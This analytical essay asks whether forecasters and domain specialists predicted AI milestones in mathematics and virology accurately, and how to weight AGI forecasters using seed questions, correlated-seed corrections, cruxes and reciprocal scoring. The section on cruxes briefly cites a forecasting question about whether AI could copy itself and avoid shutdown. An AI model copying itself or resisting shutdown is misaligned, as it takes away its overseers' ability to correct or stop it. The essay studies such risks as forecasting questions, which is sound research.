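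In 2025 Anthropic made one of the most specific forecasts from a leading company, saying that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, using every digital interface used for work, reasoning on their own through tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and acting on the physical world through digital interfaces. People will probably still disagree about whether the forecast came true. One reader of jessicata's post took the claim to cover only work that a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, which is a far lower bar than the years of work behind a Nobel Prize.

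## Mathematicians and biologists forecasting AI in their own subjects

Specialists from other fields ought to forecast AI best when predicting how soon it will do their own work. A mathematician knows what a hard proof requires, and a virologist knows how experiments go wrong. Readers can now check forecasts from 2024 and 2025 in both subjects against results.

### Forecasts for the hardest problems in mathematics

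Questions about AI and mathematics often refer to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important still unsolved. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers up to then. In the 2023 survey the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat, so the date moved a few years later while models were getting better at mathematics.

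Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's experts answered a similar question about the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem. The median forecast was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50 percent in about 2038. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50 percent and another quarter giving 10 percent or less.

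Experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts in the LEAP surveys. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the four groups of respondents (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers) gave similar probabilities. Across LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found a significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons between fields, and about 20 would be expected by chance. LEAP has no separate group of mathematicians, so we can't tell from it whether they as a group expected slower progress.

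In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, himself a mathematician, said that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. The best-known people who expected much faster progress worked in technology. Hassabis had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and would show it within a year or a year and a half. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* records that the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had talked in a podcast about solving a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029.

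In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out.

The AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Even Harmonic's founders, among the most optimistic, overestimated the time AI would need by two years for the first problem and three years for the second. Hassabis came closest. The year and a half he gave ended in July 2026, two months before the solution, and the press had already identified Navier–Stokes as the problem he meant. But he was forecasting his own company's project, and OpenAI solved the problem first.

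If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a forecaster whose median is 30 years away gives about a 4 percent chance to a solution within the first 21 months, which is how long it took. One early solution would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast. Hundreds of other solutions in the same few months make bad luck a much less plausible explanation, even though the solutions probably share a cause.

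### A forecast can be right for the wrong reason

AI has not yet solved a problem under LEAP's wording, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. For AI to get credit for assisting, five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

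These rules strongly affected the forecast of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland therefore gave a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

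The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", more than a year after AI solved Navier–Stokes. A forecast of 2 percent will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, whether the forecaster thought AI cannot do creative mathematics or, like Mayland, had read the rules. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off", but under LEAP's rules it would get an excellent score of 0.005.

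The 2030 question is still open. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes solution in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029. But the award for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication, and a similar wait would end in 2034.

LEAP's 20 percent for 2030 is therefore partly a forecast of how long the milestone's formal requirements, such as its waiting period, would take to meet. Mayland suspected that these rules had lowered other people's forecasts, and some low forecasters did cite them. The milestone in the AI Impacts survey, at least as VentureBeat summarized it, had no waiting period, so such requirements can't explain the 2054 date. In an undated snapshot, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, which falls between the other two forecasts. The question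 required a peer-reviewed proof by an AI working alone.

### How hard a task is and how fast models improve

LEAP asked its participants to explain their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues separated the explanations of high forecasters from those of low forecasters. The mathematicians they quote on the Millennium problems and the FrontierMath benchmark are all low forecasters, and they cite the difficulty of the work. One pointed out that a gifted high school student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Another thought that advanced mathematics needs a conceptual creativity that language models cannot get from patterns in text.

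Forecasters with high estimates more often cited the speed of improvement. One noted that the best score on the MATH benchmark had risen from 7 percent in 2021 to 72 percent in 2023 and 90 percent in 2024. Another argued that mathematics suits the way companies train models, because it can be written as text and a computer can often check the answer.

The mathematicians were right that the problems are extremely hard for people. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and by Mayland's rough estimate the seven problems are about a century old on average. But a forecast of when AI will solve them also depends on how capable models are and how quickly they are improving, and mathematicians learn little about either from their work.

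In a rough calculation of when AI could solve a Millennium problem, a twofold error about the pace of progress matters more than a tenfold error about the size of the task. Suppose the problem takes one person a 20-year career, or 40,000 working hours. In May 2026, the best result METR had published was a model completing software tasks of about three hours. Going from three hours to 40,000 takes about 13.7 doublings, or eight years at seven months per doubling, the pace that LEAP's experts implied. If a mathematician explained that the problem was ten times harder, the estimate would rise by 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years. If models were improving twice as fast as assumed, it would fall by four years.

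This calculation also failed badly. In May 2026, it would have predicted a solution in 2034, but OpenAI's AI found one only four months later. Software tasks may be a poor guide to mathematics. METR's figure is also based on an 80 percent success rate, while an open problem needs to be solved only once. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof, 5,000 independent attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one. Someone still has to recognize the correct proof, but checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. One person can't make that many serious attempts at a problem, so human experience gives a poor sense of how much repeated attempts help.

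Mayland tried to allow for this. He mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can be good at things people find very hard and bad at things people find trivial, and he tried not to let his own sense of the difficulty influence his forecast too much. He described Hassabis's statement as the biggest influence on his number. The median superforecaster's answer differed from his. Superforecasters gave 20.5 percent for 2030, and the experts gave 20.4 percent.

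People working in AI made the error too. AI researchers should know the pace of progress better than mathematicians do, yet the AI Impacts respondents gave the latest date of all. LEAP's experts answered about eight months later, after AI had won olympiad gold, which may explain part of the difference. Todd followed the benchmark trends closely, but he and the low forecasters on the panel expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. On this question the trends were a better guide than the difficulty of the task, but few people trusted them enough to forecast 2026.

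The quoted explanations do not prove that arguing from difficulty made forecasts worse, because Murphy and colleagues chose which ones to quote and did not score each kind of argument. Some forecasters who gave low estimates also argued from trends, saying that the fastest progress was over and that it would soon level off.

Some people knew both the mathematics and the AI tools. About 20 people worked on DeepMind's Navier–Stokes project for three years, so the mathematicians among them could watch how AI tools handled their own problem. Hassabis's forecast, which came from that project, was the best of those made in public. One success is weak evidence, and as a company leader he had other reasons to sound confident. Still, a mathematician who had worked with the models every day for three years presumably deserved more weight on this question than one who had not, however eminent.

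### The virology test

Biologists made a similar error over a shorter period. In Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated when language models would reach various levels of skill. They forecast, for example, when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

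The experts were well qualified to judge how good the best team was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78 percent had a doctorate, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants nevertheless thought no model would match the team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions, which most experts had expected them to reach between 2030 and 2040.

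The generalists' forecasting record did not help them here, since they also expected the wait to last until about 2030. An error of at least five years on something that took months suggests that both groups misjudged the starting point as well as the pace. If a forecaster doesn't know that models are already close to the best team, even a perfect estimate of the rate of improvement will give a date that is too late. Showing participants the latest scores would correct that part of the error with little effort.

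### A laboratory trial with the opposite error

A second study tested forecasts of how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete basic molecular biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models available in the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three main tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

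| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The small difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that the models helped. The virologists were the furthest off, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters.

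The virologists' main error, however, was expecting 30 percent of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the true share. That error had little to do with AI. Their gap of ten points was close to the superforecasters' eight. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. If so, specialists can misjudge how hard a task is for beginners as well as the pace of AI.

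The samples were small, and the differences between the groups' medians were not statistically significant. But Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5 percent chance that the top 15 included no virologists.

After learning the results, the participants forecast that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the last observed result, and the experts went wrong on the virology test by staying close to the last result there. Repeating the trial would show whether laboratory work improves that slowly.

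### Where specialists still have the advantage

In one biology study, a model matched the best virologists on a written test in April 2025, and in the other, that summer's models gave novices no measurable help in a lab trial. Someone who knew only the test score would have expected them to help much more. A working biologist can explain which parts of the job the test leaves out, such as the manual skill to keep cells alive for several weeks, and therefore what AI would still have to do. The virologists forecast the trial's results poorly, but that does not count against such explanations, which describe the present and do not require estimating how fast AI will progress.

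Specialists also have to judge whether a result counts. When a headline announces that AI has solved a famous problem, readers can't tell from it whether the proof is new, whether it answers the question mathematicians were asking, or whether people had already done the important part. LEAP needs its five mathematicians to make these judgments. Superforecasters could confirm that the Clay Mathematics Institute had made an announcement, but they could not replace the mathematical judgment behind it.

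Reports from people who use AI in their own research help establish what it can do now, which is the starting point for a forecast. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers how they used AI and how it had affected their work, because public discussion had mostly featured prizewinners, established professors and AI companies. A young mathematician who uses AI every week can say which steps of a proof it now handles and which it still gets wrong. That information is valuable even if the mathematician's own date for AGI is no better than anyone else's.

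## Whether any test questions can stand in for AGI

Forecasts about mathematics, virology and AI benchmarks now have answers, so an analyst could use them as seed questions and weight AGI forecasters by their scores. The weights would help only if people who do well on such questions are also more likely to be right about AGI. Nobody can check that directly yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

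### What a seed question needs

A valid seed question resolves soon enough for the analyst to score it before relying on the forecast. It also draws on the same knowledge as the target question, and success on it predicts success on the target. When the target is a volcano's behavior next month, questions about unpublished measurements from the same volcano may meet all three conditions.

A good test question for AGI forecasts would resolve soon and closely resemble the question of when AGI will arrive, but these conditions conflict. Questions that resolve within a year or two are about systems much like today's, while the date of AGI depends on systems that nobody has built.

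| Seed questions about | Resolves soon | Same knowledge as the AGI date | Success carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | Yes, but tests wear out | In part: how fast models improve | Only for people who agree on what the scores imply |
| AI revenue | Yes, every quarter | In part: adoption and investment | Only while growth keeps its pattern |
| Spending on computing power | Yes | In part: one input to better models | Only with an assumption about how much AGI needs |
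| Jobs and productivity | Yes, but the figures barely move | Closest to the full automation of labor | Poorly, since early and late forecasters expect the same figures |

Benchmark questions resolve quickly, but the right answer isn't always clear. Epoch AI points out that a July 2025 update to OSWorld, the test of computer use, changed most of its tasks, and that a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests but at most 18.7 percent in Epoch AI's, so a forecaster's range can contain one score and miss the other. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so analysts can't score forecasters on the same benchmark for long.

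A high score may also mean less than it seems to. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for a real setting. RE-Bench, for example, has seven machine-learning tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many experiments at once.

A forecast based on revenue depends on which trend it extends. Erdil (2025) estimated in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* how much revenue AI would generate by doing all the work that people can do remotely. Labor receives about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home pay about 46 percent of US wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. Scaled up to the world, this is roughly $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level seven or eight years after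 April 2025. If it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries.

A forecaster can predict next year's revenue well without knowing whether the trend will last. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, so a forecaster who assumed continued doubling would have scored well on yearly questions for a decade. After the crash of 2000, growth slowed about tenfold. Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow too, though less sharply. It had not yet slowed in 2025, when the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold.

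Spending on computing power follows fairly regular trends in hardware costs, and investors back their forecasts of it with money. To get from spending to a date for AGI, however, a forecaster has to assume how much computing power AGI takes. Erdil assumes that AI will overtake human work in economic importance around the time its total computing power passes that of all human brains, which he puts at about 10²⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data-center chips had about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, 2,500 times less, and he expects the gap to close within about 20 years. Another forecaster might think that copies of a few excellent workers would be enough, which would take far less computing power, and so could agree with all of Erdil's spending forecasts and still expect AGI much sooner.

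Figures on jobs and productivity are the closest measure of AGI if AGI means the full automation of labor, but they have changed too little to show which forecasters are more accurate. Sarma and colleagues describe a Danish study that found AI had minimal effects on the labor market through early 2024, and a trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they were 20 percent faster. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 can both predict little change in employment next year, and both will probably be right.

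### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

The 2022 tournament on existential risk gives the main evidence on whether accuracy carries over to distant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions did not lean toward any particular view of the long term. An analyst who weighted forecasters by accuracy would therefore get roughly the same combined forecast as with equal weights, while relying on fewer people. Near-term accuracy may still be useful for distant questions, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The test is also indirect, since few of the 38 questions were about AI and the long-term ones were about catastrophes, not the date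 of AGI. Participants' forecasts for 2030 will allow a better test of whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views of the long term.

The AI Digest survey's questions are closer to AGI. In Epoch AI's scoring of the five benchmarks, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the others averaged +0.059, a tiny difference compared with the range of individual scores, which was about −6 to 2. Weighting forecasts by these scores would barely change the balance between early and late dates.

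Respondents were well calibrated on benchmark scores one year ahead, but not on revenue. Between 111 and 149 respondents per question also gave 80 percent ranges. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained the outcome, but on AI companies' revenue only 58 percent did. The revenue result is weak evidence of general overconfidence, because it comes from a single question with an outdated starting figure. Still, next year's revenue is much more like next year's benchmark scores than the date of AGI is, so good calibration on benchmarks may not carry over to AGI dates either.

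*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, included another small test, which scored participants on how well they predicted the answers of their own group of experts. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but no correlation stayed significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Predicting colleagues' opinions is also a different skill from predicting events.

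### Two forecasters who agree on every benchmark

Epoch AI explains the survey result by noting that people can have late dates for AGI without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of how near AGI is. Its example is the difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. When Lifland commented on the disagreement, his median date for AGI was about 2031. In April 2025, Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years.

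Eli Lifland explains the reasoning behind the early dates in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, thought in early 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress on tasks with very many steps. If that is right, high benchmark scores show that companies have mainly one skill left to train. Once AI has that skill, it can speed up its own development.

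Erdil reads the same scores differently. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and he thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. AI research also needs experiments on expensive computers, so he expects that adding millions of AI researchers without more computing power would soon stop helping. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, the pace of algorithmic progress will rise tenfold for several months while computing power no more than doubles.

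He also expects AI to lose much of its speed advantage on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that require acting over many steps. A model could therefore get excellent scores and still be too slow and costly to replace most office workers.

Now suppose two such forecasters give identical quantiles for 20 benchmarks. The actual results fall into the same bins for both, so they get the same calibration score, information score and weight. If one gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2035 and the other gives 60 percent, the combined forecast is 45 percent whatever happens on the benchmarks, and it would still be 45 percent with 200 benchmarks on which they agreed.

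The 1.7-fold acceleration of Anthropic's progress, which led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November 2026, is more direct evidence on their dispute. It counts somewhat against Erdil's view that AI would not speed up its own development much until it had automated much of the economy, but it is far below the tenfold acceleration he thought unlikely.

### When everyone misses in the same direction

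Seeds can also fail when the forecasters disagree about them. Suppose Forecasters D and E answer 20 questions about AI progress, with higher values meaning faster progress, and AI then improves faster than both expected. D's counts in the four bins are 0, 4, 8 and 8, and E's are 0, 2, 6 and 12, so eight outcomes were above D's 95 percent quantile and 12 were above E's. A calibrated forecaster would expect only one.

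In the classical model's formula, the gap between observed and expected shares is 0.622 for D and 1.219 for E. Multiplying by 40 gives 24.9 and 48.8, which correspond to calibration scores of 0.000016 and 0.00000000015. Both scores are far below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so neither forecaster gets any weight and the model has no AGI forecasts to combine.

Without a cut-off, the result is no better. If both gave equally narrow ranges, D gets about 110,000 times as much weight as E. Say D gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2035 and E gives 10 percent. The combined forecast is then 30 percent, as if E had never answered. But the clearest finding from the 20 questions is that both forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. A weighted average always lies between the forecasts that go into it, so no choice of weights could correct that error.

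Something similar happened with a real panel of 15 experts on political violence, all of whom had calibration scores below 0.001. The classical model, which tunes its own cut-off, set it at 0.000023 and gave 98 percent of the weight to one expert. That expert was better than the others, but a calibrated expert would score that low less than once in a thousand tries.

### Twenty questions that count as five

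The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, although AI benchmarks tend to rise together. The formula therefore counts one surprise many times, which partly explains why D and E look so different.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, worked out how much dependence between seed questions matters and proposed a correction. In October 2026, users of the classical model could already reduce the number of seeds in the formula through their software, but they had no principled way to choose the reduction. Calleo's method estimates the effective number of seeds, which is how many independent questions they are equivalent to, and uses it in the formula.

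If every pair of the 20 seeds has a correlation of 0.4, Calleo's formula gives an effective number of about five. D's score rises to 0.10, which passes the usual cut-off, and E's rises to 0.007. The ratio of D's score to E's falls from 110,000 to about 15. Even thousands of such seeds would have an effective number of only six or seven. The 0.4 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the correlation for a set of AGI seeds.

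Calleo simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated on each question and checked how often they scored below 0.05. With 20 independent seed questions, 4 percent did. When the questions were strongly related, 25 percent did with 20 questions and 68 percent with 100, so asking more questions made the error worse. The corrected scores reduced these last two figures to 10 and 9 percent.

Calleo also reexamined 45 published studies with 453 experts. With the original formula, 75 percent of the experts scored below 0.05. If the seeds carried half as much information as their number suggests, the share would be about 53 percent. In three of the studies, Calleo estimated the dependence among seeds from the region, period and type of quantity they had in common. The 21 seeds in the study on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, the 18 in the study on terrorism about 13, and the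 20 in the study on oil and economic growth about 11, though these estimates changed considerably with the assumptions.

The correction did not improve the combined forecasts. Calleo simulated eight experts answering 20 seed questions, then used their scores to weight their forecasts of 40 new quantities. With strongly related seeds and no cut-off, the original weights reduced the error by 17 to 19 percent compared with equal weights, and the corrected weights reduced it by 14 to 17 percent. The original formula scored every expert too low, but it lowered the worst experts' scores the most, so the better experts still got more weight. With the tuned cut-off that the classical model normally uses, both kinds of weights reduced the error by only 2 to 6 percent compared with equal weights.

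The simulation gave experts the same skill on the seed questions as on the new quantities, so its results depend on success carrying over from the first to the second. For AGI, the main doubt is whether it does. Calleo leaves open whether the correction would help real panels.

The correction also cannot tell bad luck from bias when the same surprise affects every seed, so an analyst would still need forecasts from another period. Related seeds weaken tests on held-back questions too. If an analyst sets weights on 15 benchmarks from a year of fast progress and tests them on five others from the same year, the test favors people who were right about that year. Calleo suggests keeping related questions together when dividing them. For AI, that would mean setting the weights on one period and testing them on another.

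### Questions whose answers would change minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change people's long-term views.

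The answer to a good test question would bring forecasters closer together. Suppose an early forecaster gives AGI a 70 percent chance by 2040 and a late one gives it 20 percent. The test question is whether AI will outperform human researchers on month-long projects by the end of 2027. The early forecaster thinks this is 80 percent likely, and would give AGI 75 percent if it happened and 50 percent if it didn't. The late forecaster thinks it is 30 percent likely, and would give AGI 34 percent if it happened and 14 percent if it didn't. The gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 41 if it happened and to 36 if it didn't.

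Now suppose the late forecaster also thinks the event is 80 percent likely, and would move to 24 percent if it happened and 4 percent if it didn't. The gap between the two forecasts would then be 51 points or 46, which still averages 50 at those odds. A question narrows a disagreement, on average, only if the two sides expect different answers and would change their long-term views after learning the answer. Lifland and Erdil's benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because the two sides can expect the same scores.

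A resolved crux also changes the weights, and it changes them more than dozens of benchmarks on which the forecasters agree. In the first version of the example, equal weights gave a 45 percent chance of AGI by 2040. The early forecaster gave AI an 80 percent chance of outperforming the researchers, and the late one gave it 30 percent. If AI does outperform them, an analyst should weight the forecasters 80 to 30, and with their revised forecasts the combined chance of AGI by 2040 rises to 64 percent. If it doesn't, the weights become 20 to 70 and the combined chance falls to 22 percent.

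Real cruxes have turned out much weaker than this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. AI's near-term effects on the economy and many measures of AI capability were not strong cruxes, although people often argue about them.

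Part of the reason is that the two groups agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The cruxes were about catastrophe, and AGI dates might be easier to pin down because evidence about capability bears on them more directly.

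METR and the institute later tested questions closer to AGI in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. For example, if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute increases fourfold. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

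Then the participants forecast again on the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so most of the gap disappeared. They would have learned little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, because many already expected one by 2027. The study had only 18 participants, so these numbers could easily change in a larger one, and people don't always revise their forecasts as they say they would. Month-long research projects are still a more promising basis for seed questions than another benchmark.

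The pilot also shows that experts and superforecasters can agree about AI research and still disagree about its consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance of over 18 percent, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent. This gap did not close even when both groups assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast.

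### Several time horizons and separate weights

Test questions also need to cover longer periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that organizers identified superforecasters by their rank after a forecasting season of about nine months with over 100 questions. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann criticize this line of research for measuring accuracy without fully accounting for time. A forecaster's accuracy over nine months may be weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2040 will be.

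An analyst could ask the same people to forecast the same quantity, such as the length of task that AI can complete, six months, two years and five years ahead. If the best forecasters at six months are also the best at two and five years, short-range questions deserve more trust. But even if accuracy at each horizon correlates 0.7 with accuracy at the next, from six months to two, five and then fifteen years, accuracy at six months would correlate only about 0.34 with accuracy at fifteen years, assuming nothing else connects the horizons.

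The drawback is that test questions can take too long to resolve. If AGI arrives in 2028, a five-year question asked today will resolve too late to help anyone forecast it. Old forecasts avoid this problem, and some from both the 2016 survey of AI researchers and the 2022 tournament have resolved. But those forecasters are only a small share of the people now giving dates for AGI, and the same surprise affected all their forecasts from 2022.

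Another fix is to set weights separately for each part of the question. Sarma and colleagues divide disagreement about AGI into three cruxes: whether scaling up current methods is enough, how quickly capable AI spreads through the economy, and how fast AI improves once it reaches human level.

Suppose an AI researcher gives a 60 percent chance that a capable enough system will exist by 2035, and a 70 percent chance that it will then do most remote work within five years. An economist gives 30 and 20 percent. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 42 percent for the researcher and 6 percent for the economist, which average 24 percent. If their scores justify giving the researcher four-fifths of the weight on capability and the economist four-fifths on adoption, the combined answers are 54 and 30 percent, which multiply to 16 percent. The forecast falls because the economist's doubts about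 adoption now count for much more than their doubts about the technology.

Good test questions are easier to find for some parts of the forecast than for others. For capability, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar tasks. For the speed of improvement, analysts can use measurements of how much AI accelerates research. Adoption is harder to test, because people who expect it to be fast argue that more capable AI will remove the obstacles that slow today's systems, so slow adoption now would do little to change their minds.

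Splitting the AGI question into three parts would divide twenty seed questions into groups of about seven, fewer than half of the 15 that Hanea and Nane recommend. If the seed questions are related, the effective number would be lower still. An analyst might reasonably use scores to weight forecasters on capability, where seed questions are easiest to find, and weight everyone equally on adoption.

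## Scoring forecasts that cannot yet be checked

An analyst who cannot find good seed questions for AGI can instead score forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. The analyst can check these predictions as soon as the answers are in, long before AGI arrives. The scores could then be used as weights, but only if people who are better at predicting others' answers also know more about AGI.

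### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. Scoring does not depend on the outcome, so organizers can ask questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

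A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its median by doing the same. But if three people win a prize only when they all give the same number, they could also win by all answering zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues show that people won't settle on this shortcut if the prize is large enough, everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AGI, since Lifland and Erdil have both studied the evidence carefully and their median dates are more than a decade apart.

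The mathematics shows what happens when that assumption fails. Leaving out the cost of effort, a forecaster who reports f gets the payoff

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²

where θ is the right answer, m is the average of the others' forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is (αθ + πm)/(α + π), using the forecaster's own best guesses for θ and m. In the model, everyone's information is equally unbiased, so the two guesses are equal and the forecaster reports honestly. Now suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2035 but expects the others to say 20 percent. If the prize matters three times as much as being right, the best report is 30 percent.

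Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to compete for $100 prizes in one of three ways. Seventeen superforecasters also answered, competing on real outcomes. In the table, zero is the average error of the lottery group, and lower numbers are better.

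| What won the prize | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the real outcomes (superforecasters only) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate on their middle forecasts as people who tried to predict the actual outcomes, and slightly less accurate across all five quantiles. Both groups did better than the lottery group. A prize for matching a good panel therefore seems to motivate people about as well as a prize for being right. But the superforecasters were the most accurate group on these questions, so trying to match their answers meant aiming close to the truth.

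A second study asked for forecasts that nobody could check. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks predicting each other's forecasts of how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But they badly underestimated deaths without a change of policy. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000 and their median 95 percent quantile was 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

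Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterward, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15 percent on average. The reasons people gave included that the other team might be biased and that it might not have the same information.

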